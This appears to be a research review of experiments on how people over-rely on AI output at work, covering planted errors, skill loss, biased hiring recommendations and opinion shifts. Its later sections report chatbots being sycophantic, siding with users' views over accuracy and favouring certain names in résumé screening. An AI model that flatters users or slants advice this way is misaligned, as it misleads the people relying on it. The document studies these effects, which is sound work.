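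Another approach is to plant checkable errors in open-ended work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants did writing tasks that office workers often give to AI. The tool first produced a plan and then a draft based on it. The researchers put errors into some of the plans and carried them over into the drafts, so participants had two chances to notice them. Everyone saw the same plans and drafts, which made the results comparable. But a test like this covers only the planted errors, so a person could pass it by correcting every wrong date in a memo and still accept a weak argument.

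An employer could judge the memo as a whole by having staff write similar memos with and without AI, in random order, and asking reviewers to rate them without knowing which were written with AI. If the AI-assisted memos were consistently worse, the group would be over-relying by Hunter and colleagues' definition. This test is slow and reviewers may disagree, so it is practical only for occasional studies of important work.

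Peh and colleagues have a method that takes less effort. After someone hands in a piece of work, the researchers switch off the AI and ask the person short questions about it. An answer counts as correct if it accurately describes what the work says, even if the work is wrong, because they mark the quality of the work separately. A manager who can't explain why her memo recommends closing an office probably didn't read it closely. Liu and colleagues say outcome measures don't distinguish between accepting an output after thinking about it and accepting it blindly. The questions can help tell the two apart. But the method may favour people who read and write fluently, which Peh and colleagues say needs further study.

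Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that researchers have no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance. They want future studies to use shared measures that separate right advice from wrong, instead of trust ratings or overall agreement. They also want studies to give underreliance as much attention as overreliance. They describe measures for generative AI as "highly underexplored".

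The evidence for the existing measures also comes from conditions unlike those of office work. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used mostly members of the public recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. Most covered a single session, so they can't show how reliance changes over months of use. Employers therefore have no established benchmark for a good RSR or catch rate. They can still compare their own teams on the same tasks, or test them before and after a change in training, provided the later test uses new errors of similar difficulty.

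## When people follow wrong AI output

Even without a benchmark, experiments show which conditions make people more likely to miss errors in AI output. In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately gave some participants wrong AI output and compared their answers with those of participants who saw correct output or worked alone.

### Two experiments from 2023

Two often-cited experiments from 2023 are now historical. One used a simulated AI, and the other used GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer models have long since surpassed.

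Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating to show with each image, but the radiologists believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

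Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. No patient's care depended on the answers, which may have made the radiologists less careful than usual. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not test the same radiologists without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging.

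Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned each consultant to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of prompt engineering (how to word requests to get better output). On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it were significantly more productive. The researchers also designed a task that seemed similar in difficulty but was beyond GPT-4's ability. Consultants had to make a business recommendation based on a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the notes contained details that changed the answer.

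About 84% of the consultants without AI got this task right, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had also received the overview. The overview seems to have made consultants less accurate, possibly because teaching people to get more out of a tool also encourages them to use it where it fails. The consultants had good reason to care about the result, because the committee that oversaw their careers would hear who had finished in the top fifth. But the finding rests on a single task, which the researchers chose because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it, so it doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks in their work.

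### Doctors with training in AI

In a more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For a random half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

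Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did not lower scores in those cases, the reasoning scores in the other three were about 23 percentage points lower. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

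The course may still have helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that all the participants had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The trial also had no group that worked without AI.

### How much harm wrong advice does

Experiments overstate the harm of wrong AI advice if they compare people who receive it only with people who receive right advice, because the difference between the two groups also includes the benefit of right advice. Adding a group that works without AI lets researchers measure the harm separately.

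The first of three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) included a group without AI. Participants answered seven short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and the solver must say how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. Many people answer 100 minutes, but the right answer is five.

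The researchers gave 238 people an optional GPT-4o chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short rationale. Another 121 people had no chatbot and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Compared with the group that had no chatbot, that is a gain of 25 percentage points from right advice and a loss of 14 from wrong advice, which together make up the difference of nearly 40 points. The drops among the radiologists and the physicians in Pakistan probably also combine a gain from right advice and a loss from wrong advice, in unknown proportions.

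When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they did not measure scrutiny directly, so their count also includes anyone who thought hard about a wrong answer and agreed with it.

The 79.8% also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, since people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. People opened the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it was wrong. If it had no effect when they left it closed, the whole 14.3-point loss came from the puzzles on which they opened it. Dividing 14.3 by 0.528 suggests that wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of consultations, far less than the 79.8% in which people gave the chatbot's answer.

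People were more accurate overall with the chatbot than without it, even though it was wrong half the time. Their accuracy was 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which averages to about 51%, compared with 45.8% when they worked alone. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, they would break even with a chatbot that was right only 36% of the time. An employer could therefore see average performance improve while staff accept most of the wrong answers they receive.

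People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% on average, against 65% for people without it), and getting more wrong advice did not reliably reduce their confidence. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after each puzzle, and people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. An employee's confidence in a piece of AI-assisted work is therefore a poor guide to whether the AI was right.

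### Time pressure, rewards and trust

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, time pressure had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong advice. People who had 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 74.6% for people with no time limit.

The deadline did make people worse at finding the right answer. On a puzzle people attempted without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on the puzzles it got wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. Part of these drops came from people who ran out of time, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. Across all three experiments, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer from the chatbot and replaced it with the right one in 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less often than people without a deadline. They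 could still doubt the chatbot, but this rarely helped when they had no time to work out a better answer.

Correct advice was especially valuable under the same deadline. People who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles on which it was right, while those who used it at most once solved 34.0% of their puzzles. For staff with too little time, a mostly reliable tool may therefore be worth having even if they rarely correct its mistakes.

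Rewards and feedback made people more discerning. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% among people who got neither rewards nor feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had not just become more suspicious of all advice.

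Even so, these people followed more than half of the wrong advice. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Few workers find out within seconds whether a decision was right, so the improvement at work could be smaller.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice. In the first experiment, each standard deviation of extra trust multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by about 3.5, which would raise an 80% chance to about 93%. The researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so people's experience with the chatbot may have influenced their ratings. But the pattern appeared again in the second experiment, and it fits the survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, in which people who were more confident that an AI could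 do a task reported less critical thinking.

Reasoning ability seemed to protect people from following wrong AI output. An equally large increase in scores on a two-minute intelligence test would lower the same 80% chance to about 48%. This link did not appear in the second experiment, but it did when the researchers combined all three experiments.

The evidence on time pressure and rewards comes from one paper, which used only puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Such puzzles are useful for studying hasty thinking, but participants had no source to consult, whereas an employee checking AI output about a contract can open the contract.

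### When expertise protects people

Experience reduced the harm to the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study but did not remove it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger effect of training. The researchers gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training as radiologists) 15 invented reports of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. About half of the estimates were wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points.

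Ten residents in the early years of training recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. When the patient had cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The other ten had completed a rotation in breast imaging, and wrong estimates barely affected them (90.7% against 89.3%).

The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents gave wrong estimates a median rating of 1. The early residents gave them a median of 3, compared with 4 for right estimates, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong but often followed the estimate anyway. Some of the early residents' mistakes had little to do with AI, since even with a right estimate they put only 44% of the cancer cases in the correct BI-RADS group.

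Any of several differences could explain the contrast with the very experienced radiologists, whose accuracy nearly halved, but neither experiment tested them. The residents in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' experiment read descriptions of the findings, so they could compare the AI's estimate with a written report. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had to interpret the images themselves. The first ten suggestions the radiologists saw had also been right, and the wrong ones may have been less obviously wrong than a risk estimate that was off by 40 points.

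The residents' results also don't show whether the advanced group weighed the estimates carefully or ignored them. With ten people in each group, the study is too small to show that training gives nearly complete protection. Still, both experiments suggest that employers should worry most about people who use AI for work they have not yet learned to do.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A junior employee who defers to a chatbot might defer just as readily to a confident colleague.

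### Answers that are hard to check

Some AI output is much easier to check than other output. When AI marks part of an image, for example, a radiologist can check the suggestion by looking there. In a Swedish trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it.

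A diagnosis of a complicated illness is different, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it. In another trial in the review, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Most of its advice must have been good, so the physicians' main problem may have been underreliance. One hypothesis in the review is that people gain little from a more accurate model if they can't tell when to accept its advice, but the trial did not test this.

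Omissions are hard to check too. The review also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Unlike the other mammography experiment, this one compared the same readers with and without AI, so the drop reflects more than losing the benefit of correct advice. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result fits the idea that people search less thoroughly when the AI doesn't prompt them to look.

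A fluent explanation can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments relevant to chatbots that organisations provide, such as an airline's customer-service bot or an employer's knowledge tool. It reports that explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. In one experiment, people who saw explanations rated the answers more highly, asked fewer follow-up questions and relied more on wrong answers.

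People tend to rely less on wrong answers that cite sources or contain a noticeable inconsistency. Blanchard and colleagues think sources help because they make checking easier, whereas an explanation may make an answer feel complete. At work, a chatbot's reasons for a figure are no substitute for the document the figure came from.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of fluent wording. An explanation adds content as well as polish. Shaw and Nave also suspect that fluent answers make people less vigilant, but they did not compare fluent answers with awkward ones.

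People also can't judge an AI tool well by how pleasant it is to use. In another experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, people who used an AI search tool to choose a car found it more satisfying than conventional search, even when they made less accurate decisions.

Employees might reasonably assume that someone has vetted a chatbot with their employer's name on it. Blanchard and colleagues found little direct research on such tools in real settings, so it isn't known whether people check them less than other sources. Of the 18 studies they list, nearly all measure whether people relied on the answer, but only six examine whether people checked it and two whether they doubted it. Most therefore can't show whether people who followed a wrong answer never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error, and an employer would respond differently to each of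 these problems.

### A field experiment in customer service

Laboratory tasks are short and artificial, but *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied people using AI in their ordinary jobs. The participants were 5,940 customer service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, where two of the researchers work. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave a random half of them an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send a suggestion as it was, edit it or ignore it.

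Agents with the assistant identified customers' problems 7.9% faster, and customers rated those agents 0.042 points higher on a five-point scale. But customers were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which suggests that the AI did not solve more problems. Customer ratings may therefore not be a reliable measure of whether the AI is giving good answers.

The results also give no sign that agents widely passed on wrong solutions, which should have brought more customers back. This is weak evidence, because customers who don't notice a wrong answer won't return to complain about it. Ni and colleagues planted no errors and did not report which suggestions were wrong, so the experiment can't show how often agents accepted bad ones.

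The agents with the best ratings before the experiment did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. The chat records suggest a cause other than overreliance. Agents handled several chats at once, and when the top performers used the AI, they spent longer in other chats and took longer to reply. More of their customers also contacted the company again within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues interpret this as disruption to the way these agents worked, though they did not test that explanation directly. If quality falls after an employer introduces AI, the employer should therefore look at how people's work has changed as well as at the errors they accept.

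### Whether AI weakens the ability to find errors

Most of these experiments lasted a single session. Over months or years, people who use AI may lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes, or never acquire them.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a trial of how AI affects learning. The company recruited 52 mostly junior software developers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library (ready-made code) for running several tasks at once. All completed two coding tasks with Trio, and a random half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

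Developers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing faulty code, the skill people need most when they review an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic suggests that the other developers learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

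Not everyone who used AI learned less. Anthropic sorted the AI users by how they had worked, using recordings of their screens.

| How developers used the AI | Developers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
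| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Started with a few questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The developers who had the AI check their code scored lowest and were the slowest, though the many questions they sent it might have made them look conscientious on a usage log. But the groups are tiny, and because developers chose how to work, those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers.

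The trial also measured what people learned in about half an hour, with a quiz straight afterwards. It didn't test whether the gap would last, or whether the developers would later miss errors in AI-written code. It is evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, but not that it erodes skills they already have.

The evidence for erosion comes mainly from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of their colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI.

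The drop could mean that the clinicians had come to depend on the AI to point things out. But AI use was not randomized, and differences in the patients or the season could also explain part of the drop. The study can't show whether the effect lasts or would occur in other kinds of work. It was the only direct evidence of lost skill that the review found, which is too little to justify confident predictions about a workforce. An employer could look for the same effect by occasionally giving staff a task without AI and comparing the results over time.

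### Whether using AI more often causes overreliance

None of these experiments assigned people to use AI more or less often and then tested how many errors they caught. Shaw and Nave found that people who used the chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, but participants chose how much to use it. Some of that difference is also inevitable, since someone who never opens a chatbot can't be misled by it. The finding therefore doesn't show that frequent use makes a person less careful with each answer.

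The Alibaba experiment comes closest to measuring the effect of how often people use AI. Agents chose how much to use the assistant, and 17.9% of those with access never did. Comparing heavy and light users would have been unfair, so Ni and colleagues used the random assignment of access. Access raised average customer ratings by 0.042 points and, judging by their estimates, raised the share of chats in which agents used AI by about 23 percentage points. Dividing 0.042 by 0.23 gives an effect of about 0.18 points for moving from no use to use in every chat, assuming that access affected ratings only through use. Without known errors in the AI's output, this estimate can't show how more use affected overreliance.

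Over the four weeks, the agents also sent more and more suggestions without editing them, while the share of chats in which they edited a suggestion stayed about the same. They may have learned which suggestions were good, or they may have started reading them less closely.

Other evidence on frequency is correlational. A commentary by van Zyl (2026), *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites a study of 666 people in which frequent AI users showed weaker critical thinking. Frequent use could weaken critical thinking, but people who dislike effortful thinking may also use AI more. Shaw and Nave found some evidence for the second explanation in their first experiment, where people who got less enjoyment from effortful thinking used the chatbot more.

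A better test would randomly assign some employees to use AI for most suitable tasks and others to use it for only a few. After several months, everyone would check the same outputs, some with planted errors. If the heavy users caught fewer errors, frequent use would be a likely cause. Until someone runs such an experiment, employers have no good evidence that using AI less often would make people more careful with it.

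### How the error rates compare with current tools

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than current tools usually are on easy questions. Only some of the experiments show what people would have done without it.

| Experiment | Share of AI advice that was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 test cases (30%) | The same radiologists with right advice |
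| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | One task, chosen because GPT-4 was likely to fail at it | Consultants without AI |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases (50%) | Physicians with right advice |
| Shaw and Nave | About half of the puzzles | People without AI, as well as right advice |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | About half of the cases | Residents with right advice |

The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* got 2% to 4% of the questions wrong on a single try. An error rate of 50% is roughly 12 to 25 times as high, and 30% is about 8 to 15 times as high. These ratios are only a rough guide, because a model may fail much more often on a specialist task.

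A high error rate in an experiment exaggerates how many errors get through, but it may also make people look more careful than they are at work. Suppose an employee sees 100 answers, 50 of them wrong, and accepts 80% of the wrong ones, letting 40 errors through. If only three of the 100 were wrong, she might get so used to right answers that she accepted 95% of the wrong ones. She would then be more likely to accept any given error, but would let only about three through.

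It isn't clear how large this change in behaviour would be. Anthis, Cha and colleagues found that people used an AI less after seeing more of its errors, which suggests that rare errors could make people less cautious. But in Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so many may never have realised how often the chatbot failed. They might have behaved much the same with a more reliable one.

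The kind of error also affects how many wrong answers people accept. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers that people find tempting, and Qazi and colleagues inserted errors they had chosen for the purpose. A current model's mistakes on an employee's own work could be easier or harder to spot. An employer who needs to know how many wrong answers staff accept should therefore test them on errors the company's own tools have made, and not assume the figure is near 80%.

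## Recognising biased output

The tests described so far depend on somebody knowing which outputs are wrong, but biased output may contain no errors. A hiring tool can recommend a well-qualified candidate every time and still pick candidates from one group more often than another. An employee who checks each recommendation against the CV will find nothing to correct, because the bias shows only across many outputs.

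### A gap that no single case reveals

Suppose a tool shortlists 50% of the candidates in one group and 40% of equally qualified candidates in another. To judge whether the gap could be chance, statisticians compare it with its standard error, a measure of how much such gaps vary by chance:

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) × 2 ÷ n]

Here p is the share shortlisted across both groups (45%) and n is the number of candidates in each group.

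| Candidates in each group | Shortlisted | Gap | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 and 8 | 10 points | 15.7 points | 0.6 |
| 200 | 100 and 80 | 10 points | 5.0 points | 2.0 |
| 400 | 200 and 160 | 10 points | 3.5 points | 2.8 |

With 20 candidates in each group, a tool that treated both groups alike would still produce a gap of two or more candidates over half the time. With 400 in each group, such a tool would produce a gap as large as 200 against 160 only about once in 200 times. A manager who sees 20 candidates from each group a year would need ten years to reach even the middle row, so she won't see the bias however carefully she reads each CV.

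A common rule of thumb is to divide the lower rate by the higher one. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) traces this rule to US employment guidelines, which treat a ratio below 80% as unacceptable and say a higher one may be acceptable. The paper cautions that the rule may not suit other countries. The tool in the example has a ratio of exactly 80% whether it has processed 40 candidates or 800, so the ratio shows how large the gap is but not whether it could be due to chance. Real groups may also differ in experience, which is why Kaya and Bogers compare men and women only among qualified candidates.

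Bias in wording is even harder to count. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines how AI summaries of résumés vary with the candidate's name. In one pair of summaries, GPT-4o-mini wrote that one candidate suited the "collaborative and innovative environment" of a science job and that another suited its "collaborative and communicative aspects". A manager would take either as a compliment, but the sentences scored 0.97 and 0.06 for agency, which is roughly how far a text presents someone as a person who gets things done. A score that changes so much over a few words may be oversensitive. Still, if summaries kept using "innovative" for one group and "communicative" for another, a manager could not see the bias by reading any single summary.

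### How closely people follow biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Washington experiment on whether people correct this kind of bias. In it, 528 people in the US screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each scenario, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to catch people who weren't paying attention. All the candidates in the main comparison had men's names.

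Participants first chose candidates without AI, then with recommendations that the researchers had written to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched the rates at which three real language models had preferred White candidates. Some participants saw the reverse bias instead. The table shows the results for the better-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Chance that a participant favoured White candidates |
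|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only a little. There were three places and four qualified candidates, two from each group, so every sensible choice favoured one group, and nobody could have called any one choice biased on its own. Favouring White candidates meant choosing both of them and one of the others.

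The study's design may also help explain why people followed the recommendations so closely. When candidates are equally good, using a recommendation to break the tie is reasonable and doesn't lower the quality of the hire, but breaking every tie the same way does harm. Professional recruiters with more time and a real vacancy to fill might behave differently.

Before screening résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly a person links ideas such as race and status. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that bias dropped 13% among people who began with the test, and suggests that companies might include it in hiring training. The evidence for this is thin. People who took the test first tended to choose more Black and Hispanic candidates for the better-paid jobs, but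 none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. There was also no significant change in how closely people followed the AI.

A field study gives a more hopeful result. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a matching system (not a chatbot) offered a list of candidates, which recruiters could examine or skip before searching the CV database themselves. Recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the system's. Those who examined the system's list and then searched for more candidates produced the fairest lists.

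The recruiters decided when to use the system's list, often based on how hard the vacancy seemed to fill, so differences between vacancies may explain part of the result. The search pages also hid names, photos and gender. But the recruiters could look well beyond the AI's suggestions and viewed an average of about 106 CVs per vacancy, while Wilson and colleagues' participants had five. An employer who wants human review to correct bias should probably let reviewers find candidates the tool left out, rather than only approve or reject its list.

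### Influence that outlasts the tool

Biased output can also change what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people who had the assistant were twice as likely as those without it to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and their own opinions shifted in a survey afterwards.

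More recent experiments covered topics such as the death penalty. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that people's attitudes moved towards the AI's position even when they used none of its text. Most did not think the suggestions were biased, and warning them beforehand or afterwards made no difference. An employer who measured only how much AI text a document contained would miss this influence.

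*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how an assistant's bias can enter a person's writing. Writers in the study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Similarly, an assistant might offer a manager drafting a memo on remote work six arguments against it and one in favour. She could reject four of the seven for good reasons and still end up with a one-sided memo. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but it shows why judging each suggestion well is not enough to prevent bias.

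People can also keep making an AI's mistakes after they lose access to it, as Vicente and Matute (2023) found in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. They measured this again in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026). In the last of three experiments, 243 people sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 of the first 60 images, but was always wrong when 60% of the cells were dark. The researchers then switched it off. The table shows how often people got the 60%-dark images wrong.

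| Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with a warning that such systems can be biased and wrong | 32% | 15% |
| No AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

The warning made little difference while people were using the AI. Afterwards, people who had been warned no longer differed significantly from those who had never used the AI, but people who had not been warned still did. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant, so the warning's benefit is uncertain. Although the participants were not clinicians, the task was easy enough to do well without the AI, which makes the errors more striking.

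The simulated AI also shows why overall accuracy is a poor check for bias. It was right 83% of the time but never right about one kind of case. If those cases were applicants with career breaks, an employer who looked only at the average would think the tool fairly reliable.

### Advice that fits what people already believe

Users can introduce bias themselves, even when the tool's advice is sound, through selective acceptance, which means taking advice that fits their beliefs and discounting the rest. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, 81% of participants changed their portfolios after an AI recommendation. Those who wrongly believed their portfolio was better than the recommended one changed it as much as others did, but less in the direction the AI had advised. Counting revisions would have made them look equally open to advice. The researchers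 asked about beliefs after the decision, so some participants may have been justifying their earlier choices.

People do not always look for agreement, though. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose which AI adviser they would consult about a dilemma. In 40% of cases they chose one that shared their values but recommended a different decision, in 31% one that matched both their values and their decision, and in 29% one that matched only their decision. The result is evidence against the idea that people only want confirmation, although they may want to hear another view without acting on it.

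Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, with different instructions. On one set of questions, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time with no special instructions and 54.8% when told to put accuracy first. When a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer to factual questions, the model was right 81.9% of the time with the accuracy instruction, compared with 59.6% without it.

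In one study, about 400 people each used one version of a chatbot to discuss policy or improve an email. They rated the version that prioritised accuracy as less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, although their final emails were about equally good with either. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a less agreeable model's, and were 13% more willing to use the sycophantic model again. An employer who chooses a chatbot by staff satisfaction may therefore choose the one that corrects staff least.

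A chatbot can mislead by agreeing even if everything it tells the user is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Suppose someone guesses that the rule is "even numbers in ascending order", when the real rule allows any ascending numbers. A chatbot that offers 2, 4, 6 and then 10, 12, 14 has given two correct examples, but neither can expose the mistake. Random examples that fit the real rule, such as 3, 8, 11, would soon expose it. People who used an ordinary GPT chatbot became slightly more confident over three rounds, and the researchers concluded that its default behaviour made the rule harder to find.

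In an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, on matters such as investments and charitable giving. They first indicated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet chatbot users with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom wrongly predicted that sycophantic advice would push people further in the direction they already favoured.

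This is probably because even a slanted answer contained facts and objections the user hadn't considered. People's choices moved closer together when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments. A version made more sycophantic brought choices together less, but still didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot. Choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users, so the study gives no reason to think frequent users are more easily flattered into a decision.

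This experiment is the best evidence here on decisions because it covers many kinds of decision and includes people who worked without AI. It suggests that agreement is most harmful when it displaces contrary information, as in the number puzzle. Employees can guard against this by asking for the strongest case against their plan.

### Knowing that AI can be biased and acting on it

Most employees who have taken a training course can say that AI may be biased, but several of these experiments suggest that this knowledge poorly predicts what people do. In Wilson and colleagues' study, even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor followed them. For the better-paid jobs, an exploratory analysis found that severe AI bias towards non-White candidates made these participants about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than they were without AI.

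In another of Vicente and Matute's experiments, students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy noticed that it made mistakes but did not act on this. Afterwards, they guessed that it had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than the guesses of students who had been given a figure in advance. But they made the most errors on the images where the AI was wrong, 29% compared with 13% among students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong.

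To measure whether staff act on their awareness, an employer could borrow Wilson and colleagues' design. All staff would review the same equally qualified candidates. A random half would see recommendations that favour one group, and the rest would see recommendations that favour the other. If the first half favour the first group in 65% of decisions and the second half do so in 40%, the recommendations moved choices by 25 percentage points, whatever staff say about bias in a questionnaire. The employer should use invented candidates so that the test harms no real applicant.

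### Checks that can reveal bias

A user can check a chatbot for bias by changing one detail in a prompt and seeing whether the output changes. Asking the chatbot whether it is biased is not a useful check. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that models can pass direct tests of social bias and still show bias in subtler ones.

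**Swapping names or groups.** In a University of Washington study, three language models that ranked résumés favoured names associated with White people 85% of the time. Researchers can test other traits in the same way. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) describes rewriting the introductions of 566 real résumés so that candidates sounded either trusting or sceptical of AI, without changing their qualifications. The researchers kept both versions professional in tone because the model might otherwise have reacted to negativity rather than the opinion.

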